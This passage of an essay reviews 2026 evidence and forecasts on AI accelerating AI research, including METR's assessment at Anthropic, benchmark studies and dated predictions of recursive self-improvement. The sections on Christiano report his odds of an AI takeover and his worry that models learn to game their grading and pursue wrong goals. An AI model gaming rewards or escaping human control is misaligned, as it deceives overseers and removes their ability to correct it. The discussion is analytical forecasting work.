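The companies publish AI's share of their current output, but the formula requires the share of people's working hours that the automated tasks used to take. If coding once took half of an engineer's time and AI now writes 90% of the code instantly, the engineer is only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times, faster. AI's share of output can also grow without any speed-up. If people do 100 tasks and AI adds 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, its share is 35/135, or 26%, but the original tasks take as long as before. In an example from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 to reduce one type of software error, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without Claude, probably nobody would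 have made them.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa, giving his own opinion, and his readers applied similar reasoning to the eightfold increase in code. If every project needs the same mix of work and half of it is coding, instant coding can at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold increase means either that coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the time or that engineers now write a lot of code they would previously have skipped.

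The estimate can also be too low. Claude leads 26% of the work, but it also helps with work that people lead, so Anthropic's speed-up could exceed a factor of 1.35.

### Asking researchers and timing them

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October the average answer in informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, was about 12 times as much.

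METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it difficult to estimate their own speed-up. A randomised trial that METR published in 2025 had shown this difficulty. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Today's tools are far better, so the trial can't be used to estimate their effect, but it is still good evidence against relying on self-reports.

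Follow-up data that METR released in February 2026 suggested a real speed-up. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. But many participants no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, which probably removed the tasks where AI helped most. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve. They also measure time spent on software tasks, not on the research that leads to a new model.

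### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by measuring how fast the models themselves improved. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not test them itself.

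The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that one year had brought as much benchmark progress as the previous two. Unreleased models matter to this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

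The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two explanations METR gave for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

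From all its evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computation used to train models, was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had mattered more in late 2025. By that guess, if the rate has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. If it has risen to only 1.3 times the old rate, AI's contribution is about a quarter of the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

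Readers cannot check most of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This is the strongest measurement so far because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. But the published benchmark analysis alone is compatible with almost no acceleration, so anyone who accepts the doubling is relying partly on METR's judgement.

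### How 12 times can become twice

The staff's estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of 2 measure different things, and Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to show how both could be right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. Suppose each contributes 1 unit a year, for a total of 2. Doubling the total to 4 without faster growth in compute requires 3 units from software, so software progress has to triple. If software already contributed 2 units and compute 1, it would have to go from 2 to 5, or 2.5 times as fast.
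2. Software progress takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, its rate is proportional to

   √(labour × experimental compute)

Tripling the rate of progress with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing.

Cotra allows for software progress at two to three times the old rate, which gives four to nine times the labour at step 2 and perhaps ten times after step 3. This is close to what staff reported in the Slack polls, but the agreement only weakly supports the model because the polls are unreliable and different assumptions would give a different answer. For example, if experiments needed labour and computing power in fixed proportions, extra labour without extra chips would achieve nothing. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration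 within a year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### Tests of research skill

In one test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 got the code to run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. However, the test has a fixed goal and a program that checks the result, while researchers spend much of their time on questions that have no fixed goal and no automatic check.

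*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. People set eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so programming skill does not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the standard.

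Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score with less than half the experimental compute. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

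These trends can differ because scores rise slowly late in a run. Suppose an expert scores 50 after 10 hours of computing, 55 after 20 and 60 after 40. A model that scores 60 after 10 hours is four times as efficient, but its score is only 20% higher than the expert's after the same 10 hours. The three-month doubling is therefore evidence that models waste fewer experiments, but much weaker evidence that they reach better results. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems private to stop future models from training on them.

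Epoch AI's results look very different. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. Epoch's staff study AI and do not build frontier models, so the results are weak evidence about engineering at Anthropic. But the gap between Fable and Astra is a reason for caution about METR's main measurement, which relies on a version of that index.

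The TasteVal problems came with a score that showed whether an experiment had helped, while Epoch's tasks required the model to judge its own work. Models also do worse than people at judging which research is worth doing. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' choices of the better proposal in each pair. Other researchers agreed with those choices 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write over 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models were right about broad directions but far behind on specific methods. The comparison slightly understates the models' ability, because a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 counts as a failure.

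Anthropic has some evidence that AI models' judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a bad choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred the suggestion from the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best April 2026 model, the figure was 64%. The trend is useful, but the test compared the models' suggestions only with choices that had turned out badly.

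### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress in its models at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI plausibly explains the difference.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In a private version of the same risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the speedup might exceed a factor of 2, and METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have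 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Under the policy, expectation counts the same as observation, but if the next models improve more slowly than Anthropic expects, it will have declared the threshold met without observing the doubling.

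Even an observed doubling would not establish a growth factor above 1, because the threshold concerns only speed.

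## Current forecasts of recursive self-improvement beside the old ones

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought forward the date by which these forecasters expect AI to replace human AI researchers. Their group includes creators of *AI 2027*. On the same day, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argued that AI will keep improving quickly but that people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave odds that month on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) asked whether the new evidence made an intelligence explosion more likely. In 2025, OpenAI had already set targets with dates attached.

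| Forecast | Mechanism | Threshold | Date | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI speeds up coding, then research | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only human ones | Probably 2027 | Possibly AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 |
| Davidson | AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips | Doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency | None | Progress accelerates until superintelligence |
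| OpenAI | Agents take over research tasks | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Left open |
| Christiano | AI research by AI | Superintelligence | 1 in 3 by November 2027 | People may lose control |
| Kapoor and colleagues | AI improves fastest where results are easy to check | AI that can do open-ended research | None | Institutions still limit the pace of change |

### AI 2027 and its revisions

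*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. This was faster than its creators' median forecasts, which moved later during 2025. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that two of the creators then moved theirs earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's change in his median date for an automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasts moved in both directions as data came in, whereas Good had only moved his dates later and Yudkowsky had only moved his earlier.

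This group defines an automated coder as an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. The November forecast applies the same comparison to researchers. Like Lenat's crossover, the threshold concerns which source of labour is worth more, and crossing it does not imply that the more valuable source can manage alone. Suppose a laboratory produces 10 units of research with people and AI together, 4 with AI alone and 3 with people alone. It has crossed the threshold, but dismissing its people would still reduce its output by 60%. The threshold is also harder to check than Lenat's, because no company is likely to have to choose between its AI and its people.

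Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a simple way to date the automated coder. If AI makes engineers u times as fast, they assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. The wait until the speed-up reaches a required level U is then

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where d is the doubling time. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which points to May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.2, the date would slip by a year, to about May 2029.

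The forecast therefore depends little on today's speed-up but heavily on the trend continuing. The evidence for the trend comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys suggest, partly out of deference to other researchers.

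METR's report then surprised the group, who read its estimates as implying that AI speeds up progress to about 1.7 times its usual pace. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most start from METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either source could shift several of the dates at once.

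The grading of *AI 2027* suggests that such errors could be large. Second Thoughts objected that, by the group's own grading, AI's contribution to research speed had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted, and that the better overall grade came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the creators replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November the group judged that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the feedback had strengthened very fast or the earlier estimate was poor, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which.

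Lenat had to guess how large Cyc would need to be before it could read. *AI 2027* has a better starting point, because AI already does part of the research and METR has tried to measure the effect. But it could still be extrapolating from early gains that later fade, as R-Zero's did after its first round.

### How much research another improvement takes

Davidson, who made the 2021 estimate of 8% by 2036, now works at Forethought, a research organisation. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth argued that AI could bring about an intelligence explosion through better software alone, without more chips. Their argument depends on a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much AI ability a given amount of computing produces. In symbols,

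S = Eʳ

where S is software efficiency and E is all the research effort so far, both set to 1 at the start.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling also takes more research:

- **At r = 0.7**, each doubling takes 2^(1/0.7), or 2.69, times as much research as the one before. Research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2.69 / 2, or about 1.35, times as long.
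- **At r = 1.3**, each doubling takes only 1.70 times as much research, so it takes 1.70 / 2, or about 0.85, times as long.

If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, the later ones take:

| Doubling | Months at r = 0.7 | Months at r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 87 | 1.4 |

When r is 1.3, the equations put infinitely many doublings into the first 41 months, so they must stop applying before then. When r is 0.7, progress slows but does not stop, and software still becomes 32 times as efficient in about five years. A process with a growth factor below 1, by contrast, approaches a fixed total. In the modified version of Solomonoff's equation, b is 1/r, so his own assumption of b = 0 amounts to an infinite r.

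Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central estimate of 1.2 for r in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They drew on work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, whose estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden also allowed for software approaching its physical limits, which would eventually pull r below 1. They estimated a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period. These probabilities are no more reliable than the estimate of r, whose range includes both an explosion and a marked slowdown.

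Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Critics object that the efficiency figure may be too high, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing. A company that discovers such a method and then buys many more chips will credit all of the gain to software, even though it would gain much less with a fixed stock of chips.

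Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and computing power grows little in that time. In another invented example, with models trained a year apart, the usual method shows a gain of about 3.3 times, while a comparison at constant computing power shows 2.5 times. Measured in doublings, the gain falls from 1.74 to 1.32. The same proportional correction would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, which changes the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Measuring every few months would make the correction smaller, and the example is not evidence that r is below 1, but it illustrates how precise the measurements need to be. Davidson asks companies to publish these measurements.

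### Whether computing power limits research

Another objection is that AI researchers need chips for their experiments, however many ideas they have. Let L be research labour and C the computing power available for experiments, each measured as a multiple of its present level. One common formula for the rate of research is

((L^ρ + C^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ)

where ρ expresses how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √(LC), the version Cotra used. When ρ is negative, even unlimited labour gives a limited speed-up. With computing power held constant, the speed-up is:

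| Research labour | ρ near 0 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 9 times as much | 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 | 2 |

The predictions are close together at first and diverge only when labour has grown enormously. Davidson therefore treats the rough doubling of Anthropic's progress in METR's report, which happened without faster growth in training compute, as evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps. He sees in it little evidence about whether computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which he finds plausible. He thinks METR's findings strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion but that "it could still go either way".

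Past data have not settled the matter either. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted a formula of this kind to figures from four AI companies. They found that labour could easily replace computing power, but the result reversed when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

Computing power will not stay constant. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. This would ease the bottleneck, but progress would still depend on people building factories and data centres. Forethought's forecast does not rely on an imagined mechanism, but it could still fail as AM did, since AM's early rate of discovery did not show how soon it would run out of useful things to do.

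### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the second deadline as March 2028.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first target. It defined an intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is believable by this definition, since models also do well in outside tests on research problems with a clear score. The target is one of the few dated predictions in this history that came true on schedule.

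The direct evidence still comes from OpenAI's own metrics. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, so agents supplied about 76% of all workdays. That share includes any workdays agents spent on useless experiments. As eWeek points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

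OpenAI's intern target was about an ability, because people still choose the tasks. Its 2028 target is closer to a threshold claim and leaves OpenAI more room for interpretation. In 2016, Lenat described Cyc's general knowledge as largely complete, but people had to check its additions for years afterward and may never have been able to stop. OpenAI could make a similar announcement about its researcher unless outsiders can test it. Unlike Webmind or the seed AI planned in Flare, OpenAI's agents already work well enough for such a test.

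### Christiano's odds

Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

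A forecast of one in three is hard to refute. Suppose a sceptic gives the same event a 5% chance. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, the result will favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.4, because Christiano gave that outcome a 67% chance and the sceptic gave it 95%. If it has arrived, the result will favour Christiano by a factor of almost 7. It would therefore be wrong to treat its absence by that date as a failure like Cyc's, although a series of similar forecasts that all failed would be much stronger evidence.

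Christiano relies partly on his judgement of recent progress. Good and Vinge also trusted their judgement about machines that did not yet exist, but Christiano can see AI contributing to the research that would produce such machines. He also treats unreliable verifiers as a danger in themselves. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his worry that training rewards high scores instead of real help, so models learn to game the grading. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, faulty checking made a model worse at its task. Christiano worries about a more troublesome failure, in which models become more capable while learning to pursue the wrong goals.

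### The case for slower change

Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously. They expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, and they are starting a research organisation partly to measure whether AI can automate AI research. They disagree with most forecasts mainly about the evidence. Most tests use tasks with easily verified results, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

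Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports the idea of a gap with different evidence. It estimates that when checking the results is easy and takes few resources, models can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as they can on METR's standard set. The forecaster had expected a factor of about 4. This is a reason to doubt that success at coding will soon carry over to research as a whole, but it is also another case of a forecaster underestimating what AI could do.

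Narayanan separates several steps that forecasts often combine. Giving a task to AI does not automate the task, automating tasks does not automate a whole process, and even a faster process may not produce faster progress. He argues that in software companies AI came to write nearly all the code without making engineers obsolete, and that the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He accepts that agents may soon overcome their weaknesses in creativity and judgement, so his argument does not depend on those weaknesses lasting.

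METR's findings partly answer this, because they concern how fast the models improved, not how much code people merged. But METR judged progress on well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues already expect it to be fastest. The two sides also discuss different bottlenecks. Regulation and clinical trials can delay a new drug for years, but they do not stop an AI laboratory from training its next model. Change can therefore be very fast inside a laboratory while it remains slow in society.

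This position avoids two weaknesses of Lenat's forecasts, because it does not depend on a machine reaching a threshold by a certain date and because outside reviewers judged the papers. It runs the same risk as Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1965 correctly identified what programs could not do but expected those limits to last longer than they did. A series of agent-written papers that expert reviewers accepted would be a clear warning sign for Kapoor and colleagues.

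### Claims that fall due by 2030

The earliest remaining forecast is Anthropic's. In 2025 it predicted that "powerful AI", which its chief executive had described as more capable than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the prediction precise enough to test and considers it unlikely to come true.

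| Due | Claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields (Anthropic) | Blind comparisons with leading experts |
| November 2027 | A 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence, without a slowdown (Christiano) | Tests of most kinds of human work |
| End of 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher, more likely than not (Lifland and colleagues) | Research projects that AI runs alone, compared with human teams |
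| End of 2027 | A 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | Trials in many occupations |
| March 2028 | An automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Outside review of research done without human direction |
| November 2029 | About an even chance of an AI takeover, at full speed (Christiano) | Whether people can still overrule AI systems |
| January 2030 | A 60% chance of an automated coder (Halstead) | Software projects with no human engineers |
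| End of 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge, 1993) | The same tests as for superintelligence |

In its August update, AI Futures Project reports that Halstead lowered the model's 70% to 60% to allow for unknown problems. He and his colleagues have since moved their forecasts earlier, so the row tests his August judgement, not his current one.

Several of these claims apply only if nobody deliberately slows development, and that condition may already be failing. Fortune reports that OpenAI paused some training after a security incident in 2026. If a predicted date passes after a longer pause, it would be reasonable for the forecaster to say that the conditions were not met and for a critic to ask how much the pause delayed development. Neither can score the claim unless forecasters say beforehand what counts as a slowdown.
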